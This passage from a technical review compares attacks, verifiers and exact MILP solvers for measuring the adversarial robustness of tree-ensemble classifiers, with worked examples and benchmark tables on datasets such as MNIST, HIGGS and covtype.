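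The studies also used different forests. Those on which LT-Attack came very close to the smallest perturbation had trees of depth 4 to 8, and the MILP solved them faster than it solved the larger boosted models. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, the forests have depth 10, and the MILP reached its six-hour limit on six of the ten datasets, even with only 25 trees. LT-Attack's ratios of 1.00 to 1.17 may not hold for forests like these.

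An attacker usually can't change every feature of real tabular data freely, but LT-Attack's published ratios all assume that the attacker can. In the experiments with fixed features, preventing changes to most features raised the smallest perturbation by up to a factor of 3.8 on boosted models, even though the features that attacks use most could still change. An attack that ignores such limits could return a perturbation smaller than any that a real attacker could make.

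Studies with realistic constraints have mostly not measured how close attacks come to the smallest perturbation. Zaro's searches on network traffic ran at fixed radii and produced no estimate of r*. Chen and colleagues, who studied attackers that find some changes harder than others, avoided the problem by using the MILP as the attack. They note that the MILP can take up to an hour to produce one adversarial example, which is too slow for generating training data.

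## How do fast verifiers prove that no nearby adversarial example exists?

Fast verifiers bound the score over all nearby inputs instead of searching for adversarial examples. In the worked example, the input (2, 2) has a negative score. If a verifier shows that every input within radius ε scores at most −1, then none of them has the other label, and ε is safe. The proof holds even if the true maximum is well below −1.

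Such a limit is called a ceiling here, to distinguish it from the upper bounds on r* that attacks provide. If the ceiling is positive, the verifier answers "unknown". As ε grows, more leaves become reachable and the true maximum cannot fall, so a binary search can look for the largest radius with a negative ceiling. That radius is a lower bound on r*.

### The worst leaf of each tree

The cheapest ceiling treats the trees as if they were independent. The verifier deletes every leaf whose box lies outside the ball, takes the highest remaining leaf value in each tree, and adds these values up. For (2, 2) in ℓ∞ this gives:

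| Radius | Highest leaf in A | Highest leaf in B | Highest leaf in C | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −5 |
| 2 | −2 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | +2 | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| 4 | +2 | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| 5 | +2 | +2 | +1 | +5 |

The method proves that ε = 2 is safe but cannot prove safety just beyond it, although r* is 4. The upper bound of +3 combines the +2 leaves of trees A and B, but no input reaches both.

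Computing this bound takes one pass over the leaves, and a new tree adds only one term to the sum. So Wang and colleagues use it to train robust ensembles, where a slower method would have to run again for every candidate split. The bound is also exact in ℓ∞ for large-spread ensembles, because their widely spaced thresholds prevent conflicts like the one between A and B.

### Merging trees into groups

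Chen and colleagues lower the ceiling by merging some of the trees. To merge A and B, the verifier lists every pair of leaves whose boxes overlap and treats each pair as a leaf of one larger tree. At radius 4, four pairs remain:

| Leaf of A | Leaf of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −4 |
| −2 | +2 | 0 |
| +2 | −2 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 |

The highest sum is now 0 instead of 4. Tree C adds −1, so the ceiling is −1 and radius 4 is safe. Just beyond 4, inputs can reach C's +1 leaf and the ceiling rises to +1. Real inputs attain that score, so the verifier has found r* exactly.

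The proven radius depends on which trees are grouped together. Merging A with C, or B with C, would miss the conflict between A and B and leave the radius at 2. The published algorithm groups trees in the order they come, so it may find such a conflict in the first round or only after several.

The general algorithm has two settings, the group size T and the number of levels L. At each level it joins up to T neighbouring groups into one and lists all overlapping combinations of their leaves, adding one tree at a time. Since the overlap of two leaves is again a box, the verifier can store the pair as a single leaf and compare it with the next tree.

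After L levels, K trees form K/T^L groups, rounded up. With 300 trees and T = 4, one level leaves 75 groups and two levels leave 19. The ceiling is the sum of each group's highest value. Merging only removes combinations that no input reaches, so the algorithm can stop after any level with a valid bound. If it continues until one group remains, the ceiling equals the highest score in the ball, so the verifier is exact.

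The time and memory it needs then grow exponentially too. A group of four trees of depth 8 can have up to 256⁴, or about 4 billion, combinations of leaves. Most are ruled out because their leaves don't overlap or because they lie outside the ball, but the number that remain still grows quickly. Devos and colleagues tested the method on ten inputs from the covtype dataset with T = 2. Two levels took 0.43 seconds per input, and three took 11 seconds. With four levels, the program ran out of its 8 gigabytes of memory before producing a result.

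### Using overlaps between neighbouring groups

Chen's team also has a tighter way to combine the groups at the end. It puts the groups in a row and finds the path with the highest total value, where a path takes one leaf from each group and consecutive leaves must overlap. Dynamic programming does this quickly by storing, for each leaf, the highest total of any path that ends there. That total is the leaf's own value plus the highest stored total among the overlapping leaves of the previous group.

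In the worked example, this makes merging unnecessary if the trees are in the order A, B, C. The path can't use both +2 leaves, because they belong to consecutive trees and don't overlap, so the ceiling at radius 4 is −1. But in the order A, C, B, the path can go from A's +2 leaf through C's −1 leaf to B's +2 leaf, because C's leaf overlaps both, and the ceiling is +3 again.

Checking the overlaps takes time. On the robust HIGGS model, with groups of four trees in both runs, dynamic programming raised the proven radius from 75% to 82% of r* but increased the time from 1.4 to 4.3 seconds. Dynamic programming can sometimes save time by replacing a level of merging. On the robust MNIST model, two levels of merging proved a radius of 0.253 in 12.6 seconds, while one level with dynamic programming proved 0.264 in 7.7 seconds.

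### How close the merged bounds come to r*

The next table gives the nine released models' results without dynamic programming. Each share is the average proven radius divided by the average r*, and the times include all ten binary search steps.

| Dataset | Standard: share of r* | Time | Speed-up over MILP | Robust: share of r* | Time | Speed-up over MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.99 | 0.001 s | 12 | 1.00 | 0.001 s | 9 |
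| diabetes | 0.86 | 0.018 s | 3.4 | 0.97 | 0.006 s | 5.7 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.87 | 0.10 s | 46 | 0.89 | 0.58 s | 4.3 |
| webspam | 0.66 | 0.40 s | 117 | 0.73 | 0.35 s | 243 |
| covtype | 0.79 | 3.4 s | 105 | 0.70 | 4.8 s | 63 |
| HIGGS | 0.79 | 1.3 s | 3,163 | 0.75 | 1.4 s | 2,511 |
| MNIST | 1.00 | 5.1 s | 71 | 0.96 | 12.6 s | 49 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.86 | 11.8 s | 97 | 0.78 | 18.0 s | 137 |
| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | 0.81 | 0.59 s | 39 | 0.98 | 3.7 s | 25 |

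(The paper prints a speed-up of 4.6 for the standard ijcnn1 model, but its own times of 4.64 and 0.101 seconds give 46.)

On the standard models, the verifier's lower bound is between 66% and 100% of r*, and the verifier runs 3.4 to 3,163 times as fast as the MILP. The speedup is largest on HIGGS, where the exact solver is slowest. The verifier can also prove that an input is safe within a fixed radius. On the robust MNIST model, it did so for 78% of the test inputs at ε = 0.2.

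The LP relaxation gives far weaker bounds on the same models, probably partly because Chen's team used it to minimize the distance, whereas the verifier fixes a radius and can discard most leaves before summing. At a fixed radius, the relaxation's upper bound on the ensemble's output would never exceed the simple per-tree sum, because each tree's leaf weights add up to 1 and their weighted average can't exceed the value of the best reachable leaf. In the worked example, such a relaxation proves ε = 4 without any merging, but it would still require solving a large linear program for every radius.

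Some of the shares are less certain than others. For MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, covtype and HIGGS, the average r* comes from 50 inputs and the verifier's average from 500. The share of 1.00 on MNIST is one average of 0.011 divided by another, so the verifier did not necessarily find the exact answer for each input. Zhang and colleagues later ran a verifier on the same models and got 79% on MNIST.

On webspam they got only 25%, compared with 66% in the original experiments, and rounding doesn't explain the gap. The binary search's limited resolution may contribute to it. The average r* on webspam is about 0.0008, and ten steps from a starting interval of length 1 can't distinguish radii that small.

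### Why the bounds are looser in ℓ1 and ℓ2

Wang and colleagues extended merging to every ℓp norm, including ℓ0, by measuring the distance from x to the common box of each combination and discarding those beyond ε. The resulting bounds are valid, but they can be very weak. These are the verifier's shares of r* on six of the datasets, calculated from the averages of Zhang and colleagues:

| Dataset | Features | Standard, ℓ∞ | Standard, ℓ2 | Standard, ℓ1 | Robust, ℓ∞ | Robust, ℓ2 | Robust, ℓ1 |
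|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 8 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| breast-cancer | 10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| ijcnn1 | 22 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | 784 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.11 |

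The verifier allows each group of trees the whole radius separately. This is not a problem in ℓ∞, because moving one feature by ε leaves every other feature free to move by ε as well. It is a problem in ℓ1, because an attacker who uses the whole radius on one feature cannot change any others, but the verifier allows the whole radius to be used on one feature in one group and on a different feature in the next.

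The three-stump knapsack ensemble from earlier shows the effect. The input is (0, 0, 0), and the score is the sum of 7 if x1 > 3.75, 5 if x2 > 2.75 and 5 if x3 > 2.75, minus 9.5. In ℓ1, r* is 5.5. Without merging, the proof fails just beyond 2.75, because the verifier allows x2 and x3 to both cross their thresholds at that radius. Merging those two stumps fixes this, but the verifier still gives x1 a separate radius, so the proof fails just beyond 3.75, where it allows x1 to cross together with x2 or x3. The verifier reaches 5.5 only when all three stumps are merged. In ℓ∞, r* is 2.75, and the verifier proves it without merging.

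The same thing happens on image models, where the trees form many groups and test hundreds of pixels. On standard MNIST, r* rises from 0.014 in ℓ∞ to 0.207 in ℓ1, but the proven radius rises only from 0.011 to 0.013. The ℓ1 size of a change is never smaller than its ℓ∞ size, so the ℓ∞ proof already guarantees a radius of 0.011 in ℓ1.

With few groups, the loss can disappear. Wang and colleagues verified five robust models with 20 trees each, using T = 3 and two levels, which leaves three groups. They measured the verified error, the share of test inputs that are misclassified or that the verifier can't prove safe. At fixed ℓ1 radii, it equalled the MILP's result on four datasets and was 8.8% instead of 8.6% on the fifth. But with models this small, the MILP needed less than 0.1 seconds per input, and the verifier was only 2 to 8 times as fast.

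In the same team's knapsack-style dynamic program for stumps, all features share one radius. The program allows the attacker one extra grid step per feature, so rounding distances to the grid can never produce a false proof. On five ensembles of 20 stumps, its verified ℓ1 error was within 0.1 percentage points of the MILP's, and it ran 40 to 120 times as fast.

### Searching for the highest score

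Merging spends most of its time on combinations that can't affect the ceiling. In the example, it lists the pair of −2 leaves from A and B, which could never lead to a positive score. Veritas, the search by Devos and colleagues, instead extends only the most promising partial leaf tuple at each step.

A partial tuple contains one leaf from each of the first few trees. Its ceiling is the sum of those leaf values plus, for each remaining tree, the highest value among the leaves that overlap the tuple's common box. Veritas searches these tuples with the A* algorithm. At each step, it takes the partial tuple with the highest ceiling and extends it with each compatible leaf of the next tree.

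Before the first step, the ceiling is the per-tree sum, +3 at radius 4 and +5 at radius 5. Choosing a leaf from tree A gives three partial tuples:

| Leaf of A | Best compatible leaf of B | Best of C, radius 4 | Ceiling, radius 4 | Best of C, radius 5 | Ceiling, radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | +1 | −1 |

At radius 4, every ceiling is now negative. Every complete tuple must start with one of these three leaves, so the radius is safe and the search can stop after one step, without merging any leaves. At radius 5, the search continues from the +2 leaf, adds B's −2 leaf and C's +1 leaf, and completes a tuple with a score of +1. No other ceiling is higher, so +1 is the maximum within the radius, and any point in both the tuple's box and the ball is an adversarial example.

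If time runs out, the highest ceiling among the unfinished tuples is still an upper bound on the maximum score. Veritas also finds a lower bound by running a variant that multiplies the estimate for the remaining trees by a weight w between 0 and 1. A small w favours nearly complete tuples, so the search soon reaches a full tuple, whose score some input attains. Raising w step by step then gives better tuples. Merging can't supply an adversarial example unless it runs to the end.

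Devos and colleagues state that the true maximum is at most the score found divided by w. This holds when no leaf value is negative, but it can fail when some are, as is usually the case in boosted models. In the worked example at radius 8 with w = 0.3, the search first completes the tuple with score +1, which would put the maximum at no more than 3.3, but (2, 10) is within the radius and scores +4. The error doesn't affect Veritas's safety proofs as long as they rely on the ceilings from the unweighted search. The team prefers those ceilings because they fall faster.

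### Veritas against merging and the MILP

In the published version of 2021, Devos and colleagues compared the three methods on seven datasets. They trained new XGBoost models with the tree counts and depths that Chen's team had used, and ran the MILP with Gurobi 9.1.1. The table shows the average ℓ∞ radius that each verifier proved as a share of r*, with the average time per input:

| Dataset | MILP, time | Merging, share of r* | Merging, time | Veritas, share of r* | Veritas, time |
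|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ijcnn1 | 9.3 s | 90% | 2.8 s | 99.5% | 0.33 s |
| covtype | 37 s | 57% | 2.9 s | 99% | 0.51 s |
| webspam | 36 s | 69% | 1.2 s | 95% | 1.3 s |
| HIGGS | 44 min | 46% | 2.9 s | 88% | 1.5 s |
| MNIST | 30 s | 84% | 4.3 s | 86% | 2.2 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85 s | 87% | 0.25 s | 91% | 6.5 s |
| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | 0.66 s | 92% | 0.07 s | 95% | 1.6 s |

Veritas proved a larger average radius than merging on every dataset and was faster on four of them. The improvement was greatest on covtype and HIGGS and small on the image models. Merging was sometimes much faster on the image models because its first level removes many combinations without computing estimates.

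Merging did worse here on HIGGS and covtype than in Chen's experiments, where it reached 79% on both. The two sets of experiments used different models, and Merging's results also depend on T and L, so Veritas's lead would probably be larger or smaller with other settings.

Veritas's running time is also more predictable. On ijcnn1, its standard deviation was 0.07 seconds. Merging averaged 2.8 seconds with a standard deviation of 26, which means a few inputs took very long. Veritas never needed more than 150 megabytes of memory, while merging often failed with 4 gigabytes.

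The MILP was faster than Veritas on the 1,000-tree model that separates 2s from 6s, and it gave the exact answer. Devos and colleagues could not explain why it did so well there. On the other six models, Veritas was 13 to about 1,800 times as fast as the MILP.

Stopping the MILP early would have saved little time, because its lower and upper bounds on r* stay far apart until shortly before it finishes. It ran for 114 hours over all the experiments, and stopping each run once the lower bound reached 80% of the upper bound would have saved 12 minutes. Veritas ran for 2.7 hours in total, and 82% of its answers were within 20% of r*.

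A tighter ceiling doesn't always lead to a larger proven radius, because the binary search uses only the ceiling's sign. In the 2020 preprint, Veritas produced a lower ceiling than merging in all 12,600 comparisons on an MNIST model with 50 trees, but this changed the proven radius in only 15.5% of the searches.

The difference is clearer when the permitted region is large. For the preprint, Devos and colleagues also generated 2,160 random problems on each of four datasets. Each problem was to find the highest output of an ensemble of 25 to 500 trees when some features had to stay within given ranges, and each method had 30 seconds. Veritas found the exact maximum three to five times as often as merging. It also reached merging's best upper bound sooner in 98% of cases overall and 90% on HIGGS.

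Because Veritas can reject partial tuples that break a rule, it can also search for unusual behaviour in a model. The team used it to find the places outside the penalty box where a model of football shots gives the highest chance of scoring. Some of these places were next to the corner flags. In the training data, 8 of the 11 shots from there were goals, probably because the people who recorded the matches labelled most other balls from the corner as passes or crosses.

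### Splitting the region around the input

Abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, runs a program on a whole set of inputs at once and replaces the set of possible results with a simpler set that contains it, such as an interval. Ranzato and Zanella used this technique to build SILVA, a verifier for tree ensembles.

At radius 4 in the worked example, the output intervals are [−2, 2] for tree A, [−2, 2] for tree B and exactly −1 for tree C. Their sum is [−5, 3], but the only possible scores are −5, −3 and −1. The interval includes impossible scores because it fills the gaps between each tree's possible values and treats the trees' outputs as independent. Only the independence assumption matters for the label, and it gives the same upper bound of +3 as adding up each tree's worst leaf.

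Splitting the ball into smaller boxes lowers the ceiling. If a verifier cuts the ball at x2 = 3, B outputs −2 in the lower part, and A outputs at most −1 in the upper part. The ceilings are then −1 and 0, so both parts are safe, because a score of 0 counts as negative here. With enough splits, every box lies inside a single cell and its interval shrinks to one score, which makes the method exact.

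Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's 2019 method also divides the input space. According to Wang and colleagues, it starts with a coarse partition and refines it step by step. Within each part, it bounds each tree separately and adds up the bounds, which Chen and colleagues note is a special case of their framework. The sum is again an over-approximation because it assumes that every tree can reach its worst leaf independently, but this assumption applies only within one part.

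The tool VoTE enumerates the regions on which the leaf tuple stays the same and checks a property on each. This step does not over-approximate anything, so VoTE can test very general properties. But it may have to visit every valid leaf tuple, and there can be exponentially many.

Splitting and merging remove the same kind of error. Splitting on a feature affects every tree that tests it, but the verifier must repeat its work on both sides. Merging two trees removes the conflicts between them throughout the ball, but not their conflicts with other groups. I expect splitting to suit models with few features and merging to suit models whose trees have few reachable leaves, though no published comparison tests this.

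Devos and colleagues left SILVA and VoTE out of their experiments because both tools check a given radius instead of estimating r*. On MNIST, the developers of both tools had tested only the easiest case, changes of less than one brightness level out of 255. How fast the tools run at such a small radius is weak evidence of how fast they would run at radii like 0.2 or 0.3 of the pixel range, where many more leaves are within reach.

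### Models with more than two classes

Verifiers can also reduce a problem with several classes to two-class problems by pooling the trees of the current class and one rival at a time. The smallest radius proven for any rival is a lower bound on r*. With ten classes and ten steps of binary search, the verifier computes 90 ceilings per input, one for each of the nine rivals at each step.

Pooling the trees of both classes works better than bounding the two scores separately. Suppose that within the ball the current class scores at least 3 and the rival at most 4. These bounds alone can't rule out a change of label. But if the rival scores 3 or more only where the current class scores at least 5, the label can't change. A verifier can detect this only by comparing leaves from both classes. Veritas searches for the largest difference between the two scores at a single input.

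*Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) presents an approximate heuristic method designed specifically for models with several classes. The method is based on a more general form of the verification problem, which also covers other questions about such models.

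## When can fast methods stand in for an exact solver?

An attack gives an upper bound on r*, and a verifier run on the same input gives a lower bound. If the bounds are close enough for the purpose at hand, an exact solver is unnecessary.

Zhang and colleagues published both bounds alongside the exact value, r*. On covtype in ℓ∞, the verifier proved an average radius of 0.021 and LT-Attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.032. Together they took about 4 seconds per input. The MILP took 10 minutes and found an average r* of 0.028, though over 50 inputs instead of 500. On MNIST in ℓ2, the bounds were 0.013 and 0.072, too far apart to show much about where r* lies. The MILP found the exact value, 0.043, in only 32.5 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for the two fast methods.

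Someone without the exact answer can still tell these cases apart by dividing the upper bound by the lower one, which gives about 1.5 for covtype and 5.5 for MNIST. This ratio also limits the error of a single estimate. The geometric mean of the two bounds is wrong by at most a factor of the ratio's square root. That factor is about 1.2 for covtype, where the geometric mean is 0.026, and 2.4 for MNIST, where it is 0.031.

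The next table gives this ratio for the standard and robust models on six datasets, calculated from the averages of Zhang and colleagues:

| Dataset | Features | Standard, ℓ∞ | Standard, ℓ2 | Standard, ℓ1 | Robust, ℓ∞ | Robust, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| breast-cancer | 10 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ijcnn1 | 22 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
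| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | 784 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 14 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| MNIST | 784 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 26 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 20 | 1.3 | 4.1 |

The bounds are usually close enough to replace the exact value when there are few features, or for a robustly trained model in ℓ∞. For images in ℓ1 and ℓ2, they are too far apart, mostly because the verifier's bound is loose. On MNIST in ℓ1, even a perfect attack would only reduce the ratio between the bounds from 26 to 16.

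### Robust accuracy at a fixed radius

Computing robust accuracy at ε only requires knowing whether each input is robust at ε. The bounds can be far apart as long as they fall on the same side of ε. An input is settled if an attack succeeds within ε or a proof shows that ε is safe, and only the remaining inputs have to go to the exact solver.

Here is an invented example with 100 test inputs:

| Step | Inputs checked | Result | Robust accuracy |
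|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model | 100 | 4 misclassified | 0% to 96% |
| Attack within ε | 96 | 31 flipped | 0% to 65% |
| Verify at ε | 65 | 58 proved safe | 58% to 65% |
| Exact solver at ε | 7 | 5 safe, 2 flipped | 63% |

Suppose the attack takes 0.04 seconds per input, the verifier 4 seconds and the exact solver 10 minutes. The whole procedure then takes about 75 minutes, compared with 16 hours for running the exact solver on all 96 inputs. The seven leftover inputs are probably harder than average, since the fast methods failed on them, but even at half an hour each they would take only 3.5 hours. If the solver timed out on one of them, the answer would be an interval one percentage point wide.

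Settling the seven undecided inputs may not be worthwhile. With a sample of 100 inputs, an estimated robust accuracy of 63% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, which is larger than the gap between 58% and 65%. Running the fast methods on more inputs could be a better use of the time. If the question is whether robust accuracy exceeds 50% on these inputs, the verifier's lower bound of 58% is enough to answer it.

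A fixed radius also usually makes each call to an exact solver easier. To find r*, the solver has to find the closest adversarial example and prove that nothing closer exists. At a fixed ε, it can stop at the first adversarial example it finds within the radius, even if a closer one exists. Gerlach and colleagues describe the fixed-radius question as "potentially much easier" for this reason.

In the worked example, r* is 4 for the input (2, 2). An attack that gets stuck at distance 7 still gives the right answer at ε = 8, and the simplest verifier, which adds up each tree's worst leaf, gives the right answer at ε = 2. Together they leave only radii above 2 and up to 7 undecided. Fixing the radius therefore helps least for inputs whose r* is close to ε, and in the worst case it doesn't help at all, because the fixed-radius question is itself NP-complete.

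Gerlach's team relied on this when searching for the radius at which an attacker can flip about 10% of the correctly classified inputs. Their program stores the shortest successful perturbation found so far for each input. If an input has a known adversarial example at distance 0.05, it is also vulnerable at ε = 0.06, and the solver runs again only if the search moves below 0.05. They also changed the solver's settings to favour finding any valid solution over improving one.

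### Starting the exact solver from an attack

When the solver does run, it can start from a solution found by an attack. Gerlach and colleagues did this with the stored perturbations, and Kantchelian and colleagues did it for their hardened model, which Gurobi could not solve in a day. Neither team reports how much time this saved.

A starting solution lets branch and bound discard any branch whose relaxation has an optimum no better than that solution. Used only this way, it may not help much. In the worked example, suppose an attack has already found the adversarial example at distance 4. The relaxations for x2 ≤ 3 and x2 > 3 have optima of 3 and 2.2. Both are below 4, so the solver has to split both branches and solves the same seven linear programs as before. In general, it has to examine every branch it reaches whose bound is below r*, even if it starts with the best solution. Large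 ensembles have weak relaxations, which leave many such branches.

The attack's distance is more useful as a limit on the search. Any closer adversarial example must change every feature by less than 4, so it can't have x1 > 6 or x2 > 9. With those two tests fixed, the relaxation has no solution, so solving a single linear program proves that r* is 4. If the attack had stopped at 7, the limit would exclude only x2 > 9. The optimum of the first relaxation would rise from 1.19 to 2, and the solver would still have to branch. A modern solver may make some of these deductions on its own from the starting solution, but fixing the tests beforehand is easy.

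The limit also holds for ℓ1 and ℓ2, because no single feature can change by more than the size of the whole perturbation. It removes less under these norms, because an attacker who changes many features changes each by much less than the total.

A verifier can also shorten the search by ruling out small values of r*. For (2, 2) in ℓ∞, the only candidates for r* are 1, 2, 4 and 7. If a verifier proves that ε = 3 is safe and an attack succeeds at 7, only 4 and 7 remain, and one call to the exact solver at ε = 5 determines which is correct.

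### Reusing earlier attacks

So far, each input has been a separate problem. But developers usually attack the same model thousands of times, and the successful attacks resemble one another. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, by Lorenzo Cascioli and colleagues, examined 10,000 adversarial examples from the MILP on MNIST and as many on webspam. Fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples. This is why the team can restrict later searches to a few features, which it selects as follows:

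1. Attack 100 inputs with the full search and count how often each feature changes.
2. Select the 5% of features that change most often, and search another 100 inputs using only those. Run the full search wherever the restricted one fails, to see how many attacks it missed.
3. If a statistical test can't show with 90% confidence that the restricted search misses fewer than 25%, enlarge the selection to 10%, 20% and then 30%, testing each on 100 new inputs. If every test fails, use 40%.
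4. Keep this selection for all the remaining inputs.

Fixing the features that the attacker cannot change makes the trees smaller. If the attacker can change only x1 in the worked example, x2 stays at 2. Tree A shrinks to one test, x1 ≤ 4, tree B becomes the constant −2, and tree C shrinks to x1 ≤ 6. The search finds the adversarial example at distance 4, which is also valid for the full model because no permitted input reaches the deleted branches.

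Selecting only x2 shows both ways the method can fail. At ε = 5, the restricted search finds nothing, although an adversarial example exists. At ε = 8, it finds one at distance 7 and stops, although r* is 4.

The combined search falls back on the full search whenever the restricted one fails or runs out of time, but this fixes only the first problem. The second problem matters more for some models than for others. On MNIST, the combined search found an average distance of 0.020 for boosted models, compared with a true average of 0.006, and 0.298 for forests trained to be robust, compared with a true average of 0.277.

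The team tested both searches with the MILP and with Veritas, on ten datasets and three kinds of ensemble. The restricted search was 9 times as fast as the full one on average, with a range of 1.4 to 36. The combined search was 4 times as fast, with a range of 1.1 to 20.5. The restricted search missed an existing adversarial example for 7.5% of inputs on average and 17.1% at worst, which is better than the 25% that the statistical test allows. These are some of the results for 10,000 inputs:

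| Search | Model | Dataset | Full search | Restricted | Combined | Inputs sent to the full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILP | boosted | MNIST | 24 min | 6.9× faster | 5.1× faster | 4% |
| MILP | boosted | HIGGS | 3.3 h | 4.1× | 1.8× | 20% |
| MILP | forest | covtype | 26 min | 11× | 3.7× | 11% |
| Veritas | forest | vehicle | 43 min | 9.1× | 1.1× | 33% |
| Veritas | robust forest | Fashion-MNIST | 32 min | 36× | 20.5× | 2% |

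The combined search saves little time when it often has to fall back on the full search, partly because the inputs left for the full search are harder than average. Judging from the running times, these inputs took about 1.5 times as long as the average input on HIGGS and 2.4 times as long on the vehicle data. The seven undecided inputs in the invented example would probably take longer than average too.

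(These figures come from the version published at NeurIPS in 2024. The preprint, which supplied the figures quoted earlier for this method, has somewhat different ones. For instance, the MILP reached the six-hour limit on forests for six of the ten datasets in the preprint and for only two in the final version.)

The method needs a dataset with enough features to leave some out. The team tested only ℓ∞ and found no consistent gain on datasets with fewer than 25 features. The speedup also depends on the time limit for the restricted search. With a limit of 0.01 seconds, the combined search was 3.2 times as fast as the full search on Fashion-MNIST forests with Veritas, but it was only 1.1 times as fast with a limit of one second, because a few slow inputs used up the time.

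The paper also compared Veritas with LT-Attack on four boosted models at a fixed radius. Both succeeded on the same share of inputs, and Veritas was 25 to 60 times as fast. LT-Attack may be slower partly because it keeps shrinking a perturbation that is already within the radius.

### Adversarial training

Missed attacks and larger-than-necessary perturbations matter much less when the adversarial examples are used only as training data. Adversarial training adds these examples to the training set with their correct labels so that the model learns to resist them. This requires so many examples that exact methods are too slow to generate them.

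In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues used their fast ℓ0 attack to train a boosted model to separate handwritten 2s from 6s, a method they called adversarial boosting. Before adding each tree, they attacked all 11,876 training images, searching for changes to at most 28 of the 784 pixels (the length of the image's diagonal) that would push the score furthest toward the wrong label. They then trained the tree on the original and modified images together. Over 1,000 rounds, this produced more than 11 million adversarial examples, though each tree was trained on fewer than 24,000 images. The MILP averaged 28.7 seconds per image on a standard 1,000-tree model for the same task. At that rate, generating the examples would have taken almost 11 years.

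The hardened model needed trees of depth 6 instead of 4, and its test error fell from 0.25% to 0.20%. It replaced a support vector machine as the study's most robust model in ℓ0, but it was easier to evade in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ than before hardening.

Kantchelian and colleagues don't explain this side effect, but an example shows how it can arise. Suppose one model changes its prediction when a single pixel rises by 0.5, and another only when 30 pixels each rise by 0.01. The second model is more robust in ℓ0, with an r* of 30 compared with 1 for the first. It is less robust in the other norms, where the first model's r* is 0.5 and the second's is 0.3 in ℓ1, about 0.05 in ℓ2 and 0.01 in ℓ∞. Training on ℓ0 attacks rewards a model for relying on many pixels, but doesn't penalise it for placing thresholds close to the pixels' usual values.

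The results prove that the hardened model is weaker in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but the ℓ0 improvement, though probably real, is unproven. Gurobi's distances for the original model are exact. It didn't finish on the hardened model, so those distances are the best solutions found within an hour, which are only upper bounds on r*. In ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the bounds are below the original model's exact distances, so the true distances must be too. In ℓ0 the bound is above the exact distance, but the true distance could be smaller. The bound may also be loose because Gurobi started from a solution found by the fast attack, which the hardened model was trained to resist.

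Training for robustness doesn't always have this side effect. Chen and colleagues study attackers that find some changes harder than others, and their training algorithm doesn't generate adversarial examples. When it considers a split, it identifies the training points that an attacker could push across the threshold and assigns them to whichever side makes the split worse. It then chooses the split that performs best under these worst-case assignments. With an ordinary ℓ∞ limit, boosted models trained this way had an average r* 2.78 times that of standard models on four datasets. In a test on spam links from Twitter, training against the attacker's costs raised the cost of evasion by a factor of up to 10.6 and also made the models more robust in ℓ1 and ℓ2.

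### Weak attacks and loose bounds

The choice of attack can decide whether adversarial training appears to work. In 2026, Rajhans and Khawarev retrained their models after adding Square Attack examples, a quarter as many as there were original training inputs. For one XGBoost model, accuracy under Square Attack, averaged over all radii up to 0.3, rose from 18.4% to 34.0%. Under ZOO, which estimates gradients and so usually fails on trees, average accuracy fell from 97.7% to 92.8%, so retraining would seem to have made the model worse if ZOO were the only test.

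The Square Attack result, like the ℓ0 result of 2016, may overstate robustness because the attack used to test the retrained model also supplied its training data. A different attack might be more effective. Even under Square Attack, accuracy at radius 0.3 was only 7%.

Weak attacks also distort comparisons between standard and robust models in Zhang's experiments. On the task of separating 2s from 6s, robust training raised the average r* in ℓ∞ from 0.065 to 0.313. SignOPT, which uses only predicted labels, showed a rise from 0.480 to 0.588, overstating the robustness of both models and missing most of the difference between them. On MNIST, RBA-Appr, which searches only regions with training examples, wrongly showed a drop in average distance from 0.983 to 0.690, while r* rose from 0.014 to 0.270.

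A good attack can also rank two models wrongly if it comes closer to r* on one of them. Zhang and colleagues attacked a boosted model and a random forest on Fashion-MNIST. These are the average ℓ2 distances:

| Method | Boosted model | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | 0.225 | 0.141 |
| LT-Attack | 0.073 | 0.066 |
| MILP (exact) | 0.049 | 0.066 |

Both attacks make the boosted model look more robust than the forest, but the exact MILP solver shows the opposite. LT-Attack is almost exact on the forest, but its perturbations on the boosted model are about 50% too large. The averages for both LT-Attack and the MILP solver cover 500 inputs for the boosted model and 100 for the forest, so the difference in sample size doesn't explain why the two methods rank the models differently.

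Lower bounds can mislead in the same way. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that the LP relaxation gave a slightly smaller lower bound for the robust HIGGS model than for the standard one, although the robust model's r* was three times as large.

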